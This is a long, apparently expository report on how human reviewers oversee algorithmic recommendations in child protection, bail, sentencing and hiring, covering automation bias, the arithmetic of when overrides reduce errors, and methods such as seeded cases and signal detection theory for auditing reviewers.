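The value of an explanation also depends on the task. Wilson and colleagues cite research in which explanations were more useful for difficult tasks, and other work in which people over-relied on AI less often when tasks were easy. An organisation can test its explanations by showing them to a random half of its reviewers and comparing how often each half accepts wrong outputs and how often it accepts correct ones. If the explanations raise both rates together, they have made reviewers more inclined to agree. They have improved reviewers' judgement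 only if agreement with correct outputs rises more than agreement with wrong ones.

### Showing how uncertain the model is

A display can also show how likely the output is to be right. Dratsch recommends this in *AI bias may impair accuracy*, the Radiological Society of North America's summary of the mammography study, but the study didn't test it.

Showing reviewers the model's confidence in each output could help them decide where to spend their time. For example, a model might give 800 outputs a 97% chance of being right and another 200 a 70% chance. If those figures are accurate, 24 of the first group and 60 of the second are wrong. A reviewer who concentrates on the second group is then checking a fifth of the outputs, which contains 71% of the errors. If the reviewer saw only "approve" or "reject", all 1,000 outputs would look equally reliable.

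This depends on the model's stated confidence being accurate. If the model was never trained on a certain kind of foreign diploma but rates it worthless with 97% confidence, displaying that figure makes the error more convincing. It also depends on reviewers using the number, and the Colorado social workers apparently didn't discuss the probability on their screen.

### Making reviewers do something first

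Cognitive forcing makes reviewers complete a step before they can accept an output. The step may be a short wait, a request to see the advice, or a judgement recorded before the score appears. The veterinary radiologists tried the last of these, with mixed results. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) considers similar obstacles for people who use language models. It cites a 2021 paper by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that forcing steps reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though participants liked the most effective designs least. The 2021 experiment was online, and people who handle hundreds of cases may learn to complete a familiar step without thinking.

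The "Verify" prompts in Skitka's experiment failed. They reminded people to look at the gauges but didn't require them to, which suggests that a useful step would make reviewers check the evidence. A benefits office could require the caseworker to enter the date of the most recent payslip before accepting or rejecting the model's recommendation. A caseworker who hasn't opened the file won't know the date, and the software can check the answer against the document. The step should apply to both choices, because requiring it only for rejections would make disagreeing with the model more work.

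Asking the caseworker a question about each case works better against complacency than against the tendency to read the payslip and discount it. It also directs attention to whatever the designer thought to ask about. Varying the question from case to case would help a little, because the caseworker couldn't prepare by looking at only one page.

### Workload and responsibility

Reviewers are more likely to follow wrong advice when they are busy or the case is complicated, according to research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. The difficulty of checking may matter more than the number of tasks. Romeo and Conti cite earlier work in which people were more likely to trust a system too much when it was harder to verify, even with only one task. If so, reducing the caseload will achieve less when the evidence for each case is still spread across several computer systems.

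*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop study in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline marks or on the kinds of answer the AI handled badly. The study collected their experiences and didn't measure whether these approaches caught more errors.

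Giving reviewers a tool doesn't necessarily free up attention for checking its output. In the flight simulator, students with the aid found the work just as difficult as students without it, and they tracked the target no better. An employer that cuts reading time because it has bought a scoring tool may be wrong to assume that the tool makes its reviewers' work easier.

Making people answer for their decisions is another common proposal, and *Computer Says No* argues that people who feel accountable examine their decisions more thoroughly. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some professional pilots in a simulator more accountable for their performance, it had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

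The pilots also tended to remember seeing indications that had never appeared on their instruments but that they would have expected to see. A reviewer who sincerely reports having checked the payslip may be similarly mistaken. To find out whether reviewers look at the evidence, an organisation should therefore rely on records of what they opened and entered at the time, and treat their later recollections with some caution.

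## Whether overrides make decisions better

A reviewer who reads the file and feels free to disagree can still make decisions worse, by replacing right recommendations with wrong ones. The common argument for human oversight assumes that this happens less often than the reverse. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Models make mistakes.
2. Reviewers can tell when a model has made one.
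3. They act on what they notice.
4. Their changes remove more mistakes than they add.

The last premise doesn't follow from the others. A reviewer may correct 60 of a model's mistakes in a month and also override 90 recommendations that were right.

### When review lowers the number of errors

Let e be the share of the model's recommendations that are wrong, h the catch rate (the c of the earlier formula for override rates) and f the false-override rate. If each case has only two possible answers, the share of wrong decisions after review is

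(1 − h) × e + f × (1 − e).

The left-hand term is the errors that the reviewer missed, and the right-hand term is the errors that the reviewer added. The total is lower than e, the error rate without review, only if

h × e > f × (1 − e).

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer corrects 60 of the wrong ones. If the reviewer also overrides 10% of the 900 correct recommendations, that adds 90 errors, and the total rises from 100 to 130. If the reviewer overrides only 5% of them, that adds 45 errors, and the total falls from 100 to 85. In this example, overrides reduce the total number of errors only if the reviewer overrides less than about 6.7% of the correct recommendations.

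If right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, overrides improve decisions overall only when the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. A reviewer who overrides 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones is only six times as likely, and so makes decisions worse overall. A reviewer who overrides at random is equally likely to override either, and so helps only if the model is wrong more than half the time.

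The condition gets stricter as the model improves.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Break-even false-override rate, if reviewers catch 60% of errors | Break-even rate, if they catch every error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| 30% | 25.7% | 42.9% |

When an organisation replaces a weak model with a better one, its reviewers may start to add more errors than they remove, even if their habits stay the same. A reviewer who catches 60% of a model's errors and overrides 10% of its correct outputs removes 120 errors per 1,000 cases and adds 80 if the model is wrong 20% of the time. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the same reviewer removes 60 errors and adds 90.

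Put more simply, review lowers the number of errors if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 60 of 150 overrides are right at the higher false-override rate, and 60 of 105 are right at the lower one. If a case has three or more possible answers, an override can replace one wrong answer with another, so h should count only the overrides that give the right answer.

So far, every error has counted the same. In child protection, failing to visit a child in danger is usually much worse than visiting a family that didn't need it. If A is the harm from each error the reviewer removes and B the harm from each error the reviewer adds, review reduces harm only if

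A × h × e > B × f × (1 − e).

Suppose a missed child counts as 5 units of harm and an unnecessary visit as 1. If the reviewer who raised total errors to 130 caught 60 children who would have been missed and added 90 unnecessary visits, the review prevented 300 units of harm and caused 90, a net reduction of 210. If the reviewer who lowered the total to 85 avoided 60 unnecessary visits but missed 45 more children, the review prevented 60 units and caused 225, so it increased harm by 165 units despite reducing the number of errors.

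Real reviewers both introduce and correct errors of each kind, so the organisation needs four counts instead of two. It should also decide how much weight to give each count before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to choose weights that make its process look good. The design of Spain's VioGén system settled part of this choice by letting officers raise a risk level but not lower it.

### Which errors a reviewer could notice

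Models make mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review in which six pretrial risk tools scored between 64% and 73%, compared with 76% for the Colorado model on the same ranking measure. But a prediction can be wrong in several ways, and reviewers can't detect every kind of error.

A model may receive faulty data, which a reviewer can discover from the file. It may lack a fact that the reviewer has, such as what a caller said on the phone. Or it may give a sound probability, and the less likely outcome happens anyway. If ten defendants each have a 20% risk of missing court, about two will miss it, and possibly nobody could have known which two. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* similarly distinguishes diagnosis, where someone could in principle find the right answer, from predictions of behaviour, where people and models will both make some mistakes.

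Even when people have the useful facts, they may weigh them badly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Kleinberg and others on bail judges, who released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their general approach without their inconsistency. In simulations, following a risk model could have cut crime (mostly measured as missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%.

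Those judges were not reviewing the model's recommendations, so the research tests their predictions rather than their overrides. In another comparison in the same review, from the Wisconsin bail trial, the formula's recommendations produced more errors than the judge's unaided decisions because the formula recommended cash bail too often. Whether a reviewer can improve on a model therefore depends partly on how good the model is.

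The assumption that reviewers act on what they notice is weak where disagreeing with the model takes them extra time or could lose them money or their job. But reviewers in some of the places studied did disagree often, and the results of their overrides can be examined.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Some of the best evidence that reviewers can spot a bad score comes from the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, hotline workers have seen a score from 1 to 20 for most reports on which they have a choice. They also have the caller's account and the county's records on the family. For a time, a software fault replaced some of the model's inputs with zeros, so the scores they saw were sometimes too high or too low.

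*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* uses data on 11,802 reports to compare workers' decisions with both the displayed score and the score the model would have given with correct data. The decisions fitted the correct score better, although the workers had never seen it. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers sent an investigator to almost 60% of families whose score should have been higher, and to around 30% of the others. The workers seem to have been right, because the agency later provided services to more than half of the underrated families it investigated in that band, compared with 15% of the others it investigated.

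Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high, and clearly noticed them only at the top of the scale. A very high score produced a flag that only a supervisor could override. Staff overrode 34% of all flags and 43% of the mistaken ones, and the agency did not investigate those reports.

Whether this is a good result depends on what counts as a wrong recommendation. If one flag in ten was mistaken, then out of 1,000 flagged reports, staff would have overridden 43 of the 100 mistaken flags and 297 of the 900 correct ones. Measured against the corrected score, they would have increased the number of errors from 100 to 354. But the corrected score can also be wrong about a child, because it still leaves out the caller's allegation, so many of those 297 overrides may have been sensible. The study is good evidence that workers can compensate for faulty data, but much weaker evidence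 of how often they were right to overrule the model when its data were correct.

The workers could also look up the correct records themselves, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people who have always worked with the score would do as well.

### Overrides and unequal treatment

Overrides can also change how a system treats different groups. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared Allegheny County's actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. Under that policy, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The gap was 9 points in the actual decisions, which workers made using the score.

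The county then supplied better data, and the team repeated the analysis. The table shows both sets of results, from Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone: Black and white children investigated | 71.0% and 51.0% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Workers with the score: Black and white children investigated | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
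| Gap, algorithm alone | 20.0 points | 17.9 points |
| Gap, workers with the score | 9.0 points | 7.1 points |
| Accuracy, algorithm alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy, workers with the score | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The racial gap finding held, but the accuracy comparison reversed, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude which was more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is fair, because it judges workers by how well they predict the outcomes the tool was built to predict, while the workers were trying to do something else. One worker, described in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), looked at parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant.

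The county has never let the algorithm decide alone, so the 17.9-point gap is hypothetical. Before the tool was introduced, workers investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children, according to the corrected data. That 7.8-point gap is close to the 7.1-point gap with the tool. On these figures, workers mostly kept the algorithm from widening the gap.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) covers a longer period, from 2010 to 2020, and its findings are more favorable to the tool. The researchers found that introducing the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 points, from about 11. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, nearly half. Judged by later removals, unnecessary investigations and missed cases became less common for both Black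 and white children.

Two of the three researchers helped to develop the tool, and removal is only a proxy for harm, as it was in Colorado. Still, the narrowing was concentrated among high-risk reports, which the agency investigates by default unless a supervisor intervenes. Rittenhouse and colleagues' finding that workers were more even-handed with the tool than without it is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that workers using the tool were more even-handed than the algorithm alone.

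In Kentucky, overrides widened the racial gap in bail decisions after a reform used a risk score to set a recommended default. Albright's study, as summarised by Lee and colleagues, found that judges overrode the default with harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often, so defendants' outcomes depended partly on where they lived. According to Cheng and colleagues, the resulting decisions were more unequal than either the recommendations or the judges' earlier decisions.

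A recruitment study found a more encouraging result for gender. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, an algorithm listed 100 candidates from a database of over 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could use the list or search for themselves, without seeing names, photos or gender. The researchers took the share of available women whom recruiters contacted and divided it by the same share for men, so that 1 means equal treatment.

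The ratio was 0.813 when recruiters skipped the list and 0.854 when they used it. It would have been 0.699 if Jobindex had simply contacted the algorithm's top candidates. The ratio also rose with recruiters' attention, from 0.734 for candidates whose summaries they saw to 0.783 for those they clicked on and 0.854 for those they contacted.

The recruiters chose when to use the list, so the two sets of vacancies may have differed. The ratio for the algorithm's top picks was 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters used the list and 0.699 for all vacancies, which hints at such a difference. The measure also compares all women with all men in the database, whatever their qualifications, so a month with many vacancies for electricians would probably lower it. Kaya and Bogers show that recruiters contacted a more balanced group than the algorithm would have, but not that they found better candidates.

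### Overrides that make predictions worse

Hiring also provides some of the clearest evidence against overrides. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 employers of low-skilled service workers that had introduced a job test but still let managers hire whom they liked. Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often went against the test tended to hire people who left sooner. If managers had mostly been acting on useful information that the test missed, their exceptions should have done at least as well as applicants who scored higher. Length of stay is only one measure of a good hire, but it matters in jobs where many people leave within months.

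Courts are harder to study, because nobody can observe whether a defendant whom a judge jailed would have committed a crime if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang addressed this by using the random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges. They found that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the rest did better.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which predicts little about misconduct. Extra facts from the case reports helped predict only the better judges' decisions, which suggests that these judges were using relevant information the algorithm lacked. The study covered only 62 judges, so the better group was very small. Even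 so, an average over all reviewers can hide a few whose overrides improve decisions.

Stevenson and Doleac examined a risk score that Virginia introduced for felony sentencing in 2003, partly to keep low-risk people out of prison. Lee and colleagues report that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but used the scores less over time. Public safety did not improve as the tool's designers had expected. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges departed from the advice in ways that lengthened sentences for Black defendants. If judges had always followed the advice, sentences would probably have been shorter, with fewer people in prison and slightly more reoffending, but this estimate comes from a fairly rough simulation.

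The Virginia judges were also lenient with young defendants, despite their high risk scores. This was a mistake as a prediction, because young people reoffend more often, but it may still have been the right sentence, since many people think the young deserve less punishment for the same act. A study that counts every departure from a risk score as an error could therefore count right decisions as wrong. The condition for review above has the same problem, because it requires everyone to agree on what a right decision is.

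It also matters which of the model's errors reviewers catch, because a decent catch rate is much less reassuring if they miss the largest errors. Lee and colleagues note that in an online experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people monitoring an algorithm's recommendations were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate. By contrast, the Allegheny workers seemed to respond to large errors in the score, perhaps partly because they had records to check it against.

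### When people and models do better together

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. A person and a model together can miss this demanding standard and still do better than the person alone, which is often the realistic alternative when the law doesn't allow the model to decide by itself. But the finding counts against the assumption that adding a person to a good model must improve its decisions.

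Combinations of people and a system did better when the people alone outperformed the system. Grimon and Mills draw a related lesson from the analysis, that people need to know more than the algorithm about some part of the task and to know which part that is. The Colorado agency had arranged its work this way, so that only the workers had the current allegation. This gave them an obvious reason to do more than read the score.

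Teams with the score did not investigate more of the high-scoring children, but they seem to have made better choices about which children to investigate. Investigators recorded injuries that predated their visit about 85% more often in families chosen by these teams than in families chosen by teams without the score. The investigators didn't know the score, so it is unlikely to have influenced what they looked for. Teams with the score also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often in their notes. Almost all of the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those where the team had noted that something was unclear.

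Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone. They assumed that the agency would have investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, and they made assumptions about the results that favored the algorithm. Teams with the score still did slightly better than this policy, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that teams with the score beat unaided workers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they beat the algorithm alone.

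They also compared children with the top score of 20 whom teams decided not to investigate. Later harm among these children was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team could not see the score, but only 0.1 above average when it could. When teams saw a 20 and still decided against a visit, the child usually turned out to be fairly safe. Forcing teams to investigate every 20 would have used many visits for little benefit.

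The results from Colorado and Allegheny County suggest that overrides are most useful when reviewers have information the model lacks. The Kentucky and Virginia results are a warning that this information can include a defendant's race. An organisation therefore has to find out which facts its reviewers act on.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green objects to oversight policies, citing evidence that people are often poor at the job these policies give them. Green argues that the policies also do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a tool that should have been rejected. For example, a council that would never let software with a 30% error rate cut people's benefits may accept the same software once someone says that a caseworker will check each case.

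European law strengthens this argument, because a reviewer's meaningful involvement can change what an agency may legally do as well as how the public feels about it.

The other harm is to accountability, since the agency and the vendor can blame a caseworker who didn't choose the tool and can't change it. That gives the agency and the vendor less reason to reduce the error rate, even though they have the most power over it.

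Green would make the institution, rather than the individual reviewer, the main safeguard. Before using a tool, an agency would have to justify it publicly, show that the proposed oversight works, and get approval through a democratic process. In terms of the condition above, the agency would have to show that h is high and f is low for its own staff and tool, rather than assume it.

The Allegheny and Colorado results count against the strongest version of Green's claim, that people can't do this kind of oversight. They are compatible with Green's proposal, since both agencies let researchers study what their workers did, which is roughly the evidence Green wants. A harder problem for the proposal is that an agency can't fully test its reviewers on a tool it isn't yet using. The Colorado agency learned what its teams would do by running a trial on real families. A sensible version of the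 proposal would probably have to allow limited trials before full approval.

Requiring proof only from new tools also favours existing practice, which may never have been tested. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, before Allegheny County had a score, its workers investigated Black children at a rate about 6 percentage points higher than white children with the same estimated risk. An agency that rejects a tool because human oversight of it is unproven keeps whatever errors its staff were already making. Green's proposal is easiest to defend where the old process works tolerably well or a wrong decision would be hard to undo.

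### What accuracy leaves out

Defenders of human review can also reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. People may want a human being to consider their case out of respect for them as individuals, even if the decision is no more likely to be right. They may also want someone who can listen to an objection and change the decision, and a particular person to be accountable for it. Error counts measure none of these, so a study that finds no improvement in accuracy can't settle whether the review was worthwhile.

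This reply is strong, but it supports far fewer review arrangements than its defenders sometimes suggest. Having a doctor sign denials in batches without opening a file is no more respectful to patients than having software issue them. Dignity requires someone to consider the case, and a reviewer who does so will usually meet the tests for meaningful involvement anyway.

Whether a decision can be contested depends even more on the person it affects. In the philosophical paper *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises research on human oversight for focusing on whether the professionals who use the system, such as judges or recruiters, exercise sound judgement. This research gives less attention to whether the person being judged can understand and question the decision. Many of the reviewers in this field never speak to that person. The Colorado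 teams may well have made better decisions with the score, but the families they decided not to visit often never knew a decision had been made.

People can also contest decisions that nobody reviewed beforehand, if the organisation explains the result and promptly hears anyone who objects. Ji describes research on "recourse", a person's ability to get an unfavourable automated decision reversed, for instance by learning what would have to change. But, as with rejected job applicants, the chance to contest a decision helps only those who object, and the low appeal rates in American health insurance suggest that most people with a wrong decision would not.

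Responsibility is the hardest of the three to secure with a reviewer. A reviewer can fairly be held responsible for a decision only if they had the time, information and power to decide otherwise. If they didn't, naming them as the decision maker shifts blame in the way Green describes. An organisation can instead hold the reviewer responsible for how they handled the case, and a senior official responsible for the choice of model and the conditions of the review.

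Even if these values justify a review that lowers accuracy, some people are worse off because of it. In the example with a false-override rate of 10%, a person considers all 1,000 cases, and 30 more people than before get the wrong outcome. Some organisations could reasonably accept that, particularly if the wrong outcomes are minor and easy to reverse. It is much harder to justify if the 30 people go to jail, and they would probably disagree that the review treated them with more respect.

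## Writing down the arrangement and showing that it works

Whether an organisation defends its reviews as accurate, respectful or responsible, it has to show that they happen as described. Many descriptions are too vague to check. If the invented employer writes that its managers "give due consideration to every candidate", no record could prove it wrong, because the employer hasn't said what a manager has to do. It could instead write that a manager reads every application before rejecting anyone, which would be disproved by a single application that was rejected without being opened.

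### Seven clauses for the hiring round

The table rewrites the employer's arrangement as seven claims of this kind. The numbers in it are the employer's own choices.

| Clause | Claim | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of every score band | A manager reads every green, amber and red application before rejecting anyone | Logs of rejected applications that nobody opened, or that someone opened for a few seconds |
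| Order of display | The colour appears only after the manager has recorded a provisional decision | A screenshot that shows the colour earlier, or a queue sorted by score |
| Override authority | A manager can invite a red applicant or reject a green one without approval | A trial override that needs a second signature or never takes effect |
| Effort | Agreeing and disagreeing with the model take the same steps | A timed walk-through in which disagreeing takes longer |
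| Caseload | No manager gets more than 60 applications a day | Work lists with more than 60 applications |
| Protection from penalty | Disagreeing with the model never lowers a manager's appraisal or pay | A bonus formula that includes agreement with the model, or managers who say in confidence that they accept scores they believe are wrong |
| Power to suspend the tool | The head of recruitment can switch off the scoring within an hour, and hiring continues without it | A drill in which the scoring is still running after an hour, or hiring stops |

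An employer can find some contradictions in the written arrangement before collecting any evidence. At 60 applications a day, one manager needs almost 17 working days to read all 1,000. If interviews start ten working days after the vacancy closes, an employer with one manager can't comply with both the coverage clause and the caseload clause.

The employer could also provide the legal safeguards and let the software reject the red applications, but the coverage clause would then have to say so. This is less generous than reading every application, but it is better than promising to read them all and not doing it.

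Each clause also needs to specify what happens if it isn't followed. If the logs show that managers rejected 40 red applications without opening them, someone should read those applications and correct any mistakes, because recording the problem doesn't change the rejections.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Policy text and training records are the weakest evidence, because they mostly show what the organisation wanted to happen. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and issued automated debt notices to people on benefits. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because internal targets rewarded volume.

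Organisations' own accounts of their checking aren't much better. The ICO's draft impact assessment cites government research in which 84% of organisations that use AI said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. These figures are hard to reconcile with the ICO's own recruitment work, which found that 16 of 37 employers were probably letting their tools make the decisions.

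Screenshots and walk-throughs show what the software allows. For the effort clause, a screen that takes one click to accept but requires a form to reject is enough to show that rejecting takes more effort, regardless of the written policy. The employer should take the screenshots from a manager's account on the live system, because a vendor's brochure may show functions that the employer has switched off. Screenshots don't show whether anyone has ever used the override button.

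Logs record what people did in real cases, including who opened a file, for how long, and what they decided, but not whether they were thinking about the file. Tests such as seeded cases give better evidence of attention, because a reviewer who catches a planted mistake must have noticed something.

Outcomes are the strongest evidence, since the purpose of a review is to hire better people or protect more children. But they take the longest to collect and depend on much besides the review. The Colorado trial ran for 16 months, and its effect on the broader index of harm was barely significant. Employers get no outcome data on the applicants they reject.

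This ranking orders evidence by how much it shows about the quality of a review, and it doesn't hold for every clause. For example, the bonus formula would show that a manager is free to disagree without losing a bonus, but no number of good hires would show this.

### Review times and override rates

Review time is the easiest measure to take from the logs, and it is most useful when the employer separates it by score band. Suppose managers spend an average of six minutes on each green application, five on each amber and eight seconds on each red. The average over all 1,000 applications is 2.8 minutes, which looks hurried but possible, but the red-band average shows that managers aren't reading those applications at all.

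Short times are better evidence than long ones. A manager can't read an application in eight seconds, but can leave one open for eight minutes while answering the phone. Some applications, such as blank forms, deserve only a few seconds. To allow for this, the employer can hide the colours on a random sample of applications. If red applications take three minutes when the colour is hidden and eight seconds when it is shown, their content doesn't explain the difference.

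The override rate is ambiguous by itself, for the reasons given earlier, but it can still contradict what an employer says about its model and its managers. An employer might claim that 10% of the model's outputs are wrong and that its managers catch 60% of those errors. Then 6% of reviews should end in a justified override. The probability that 100 reviews contain none is

(1 − 0.10 × 0.60)^100 = 0.94^100 ≈ 0.002,

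or about 0.2%. Mistaken overrides would make an empty record even less likely. An employer with no overrides in 100 reviews should therefore give up at least one of its two claims. After only 49 reviews without an override, the probability is already below 5%.

The calculation doesn't show which claim is false. If only 2% of the outputs were wrong, the same managers would get through 100 reviews without a justified override about 30% of the time. The calculation also assumes that errors occur independently. If most errors come from one faulty batch of CVs, a long run without overrides before that batch arrives is less surprising.

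### Seeded cases

To measure the catch rate directly, the organisation needs cases in which it knows that the output is wrong. Airports have a well-developed version of this test, called Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes. It inserts realistic but fictional threats into the X-ray images that security staff are checking. The threats appear at unpredictable times, and staff learn immediately whether they caught or missed one. The test also counters the complacency that a good model encourages.

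The ICO has suggested something similar for AI. *Human review*, a page of its audit toolkit, lists "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately supplies misleading information, as an option for checking that a reviewer's contribution is meaningful. The page gives no detail about how to run such an exercise.

The invented employer could start with old applications on which several experienced readers agree. It changes the names and dates, gives some applications the wrong colour and others the right one, and puts them all into the normal queue. It needs the correctly coloured applications to measure the false-override rate. Without them, a reviewer could appear to perform perfectly by disagreeing with every colour. Someone must remove the test applications before they take an interview slot from a real applicant. The employer should never attach a wrong colour to a live application,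 since a manager who misses the error could reject a real person.

The result depends largely on which errors are chosen. Almost anyone will notice a green score on an application for a different job, but few will notice that the model misread a foreign qualification. The best source of errors is the model's own past mistakes, which the employer can find by rereading old decisions.

Say the managers see 30 seeded errors and catch 18. The observed catch rate is 60%, but 30 cases leave a lot of room for luck. The Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating the uncertainty of a percentage, is

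[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.6 and n = 30, it runs from about 42% to 75%. The managers may be catching three errors in four or fewer than half.

| Seeded errors | Caught | Observed catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 21% to 94% |
| 30 | 18 | 60% | 42% to 75% |
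| 100 | 60 | 60% | 50% to 69% |

An employer that claims its managers catch at least half of the model's errors would need about 100 seeded errors to support the claim, even if the true rate is 60%. It can collect these over several hiring rounds if the model and the process stay the same. The top row shows why the test is unsuitable for comparing colleagues. If ten managers each see three seeded errors, any one manager's result means almost nothing.

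The employer should also decide in advance what result would count as a failure. The ICO expects organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerances when they test a system. Doing the same is useful when testing reviewers, because someone who sees a result of 18 out of 30 before choosing the standard could judge it a success or a failure.

### Second readings and the accuracy of overrides

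Seeded cases test for errors the organisation thought of. To find others, it can have a second person decide a random sample of real cases again. In the hiring round, this would cover all three bands, including the sample below the cut-off. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential version of this "four-eyes" check, in which the second person confirms or challenges the first decision, from a parallel one, in which neither person knows what the other decided. The parallel version is better for measurement because a second person who sees the first decision may anchor on it, just as the first person may have anchored on the score. For the same reason, the second person shouldn't see the score either.

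A disagreement between the two readers doesn't show who was wrong, because both might have applied a vague standard sensibly. The employer therefore needs a comparison, such as how often two readers agree when neither has seen a colour. If that rate is 85%, and the rate between a second reader and managers who saw the colour is 84%, the colour probably isn't causing much trouble. If the second rate is 65%, the colour may be causing trouble.

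Second readings normally happen after decisions have taken effect. The EDPS points out that harm may already have occurred by then, and that people outside the sample may suffer the same error without anyone noticing. The employer can reduce the first problem by rereading the sample before sending the rejection emails.

Override accuracy is the share of overrides that prove right. When a case has two possible answers, override accuracy must be above 50% for the review to reduce errors, as the earlier condition implies. A random sample of all decisions is an inefficient way to measure it, because if managers override 5% of scores, 100 files will contain only about five overrides. The employer should draw a separate sample of overrides, or reread all of them if there are only a few dozen.

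Override accuracy doesn't measure how many errors a manager misses. A manager who overrides five scores in a year and is right every time has an accuracy of 100%, but may have missed 95 other errors. Interviews give some evidence of whether a manager was right to invite a red applicant, but the employer has to rely on second readings to check whether a manager was right to reject a green one.

### Telling good judgement from suspicion

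Reviewers can raise their catch rate just by disagreeing with the model more often, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean they have become better at spotting errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to separate the ability to spot errors from the tendency to disagree. The theory describes how people pick out a signal, such as a faint blip on a radar screen, from background noise. In oversight, the signal is an error by the model.

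Each case gives the reviewer some evidence that the output is wrong. Wrong outputs give more of this evidence on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, because some correct outputs look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer overrides the output when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is where the reviewer sets the threshold. When c is zero, the threshold is halfway between the averages. When c is positive, the reviewer needs more evidence than that to override, and so tends to accept outputs.

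The organisation can calculate both from the catch rate H and the false-override rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For a catch rate H of 60% and a false-override rate F of 10%, z(H) is 0.25 and z(F) is −1.28. That gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.5, so the reviewer can partly tell right outputs from wrong ones and tends to accept outputs.

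The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, when either number changes.

| Reviewer | d′ | c | Catch rate | False-override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.53 | 0.51 | 60% | 10% | 130 |
| More suspicious | 1.53 | 0 | 78% | 22% | 221 |
| Overrides only clear errors | 1.53 | 1.43 | 25% | 1.4% | 87 |
| Better informed | 2.50 | 0.51 | 77% | 4% | 58 |

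The suspicious reviewer catches many more errors than the original reviewer, but the total number of wrong decisions still rises to 221, because there are nine times as many right outputs as wrong ones, and the reviewer overrides some of them by mistake. With these numbers, a reviewer who accepts more readily than the original one makes the fewest wrong decisions, so a bias towards accepting is not always a fault.

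That changes if missed errors are worse than mistaken overrides. If e is again the share of wrong outputs, and A and B are the harm from a missed error and from a mistaken override, the best threshold is

c = ln[(1 − e) × B / (e × A)] / d′.

If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, this gives 1.43. If a missed error is five times as bad, it gives 0.38, which requires slightly more suspicion than at the starting point.

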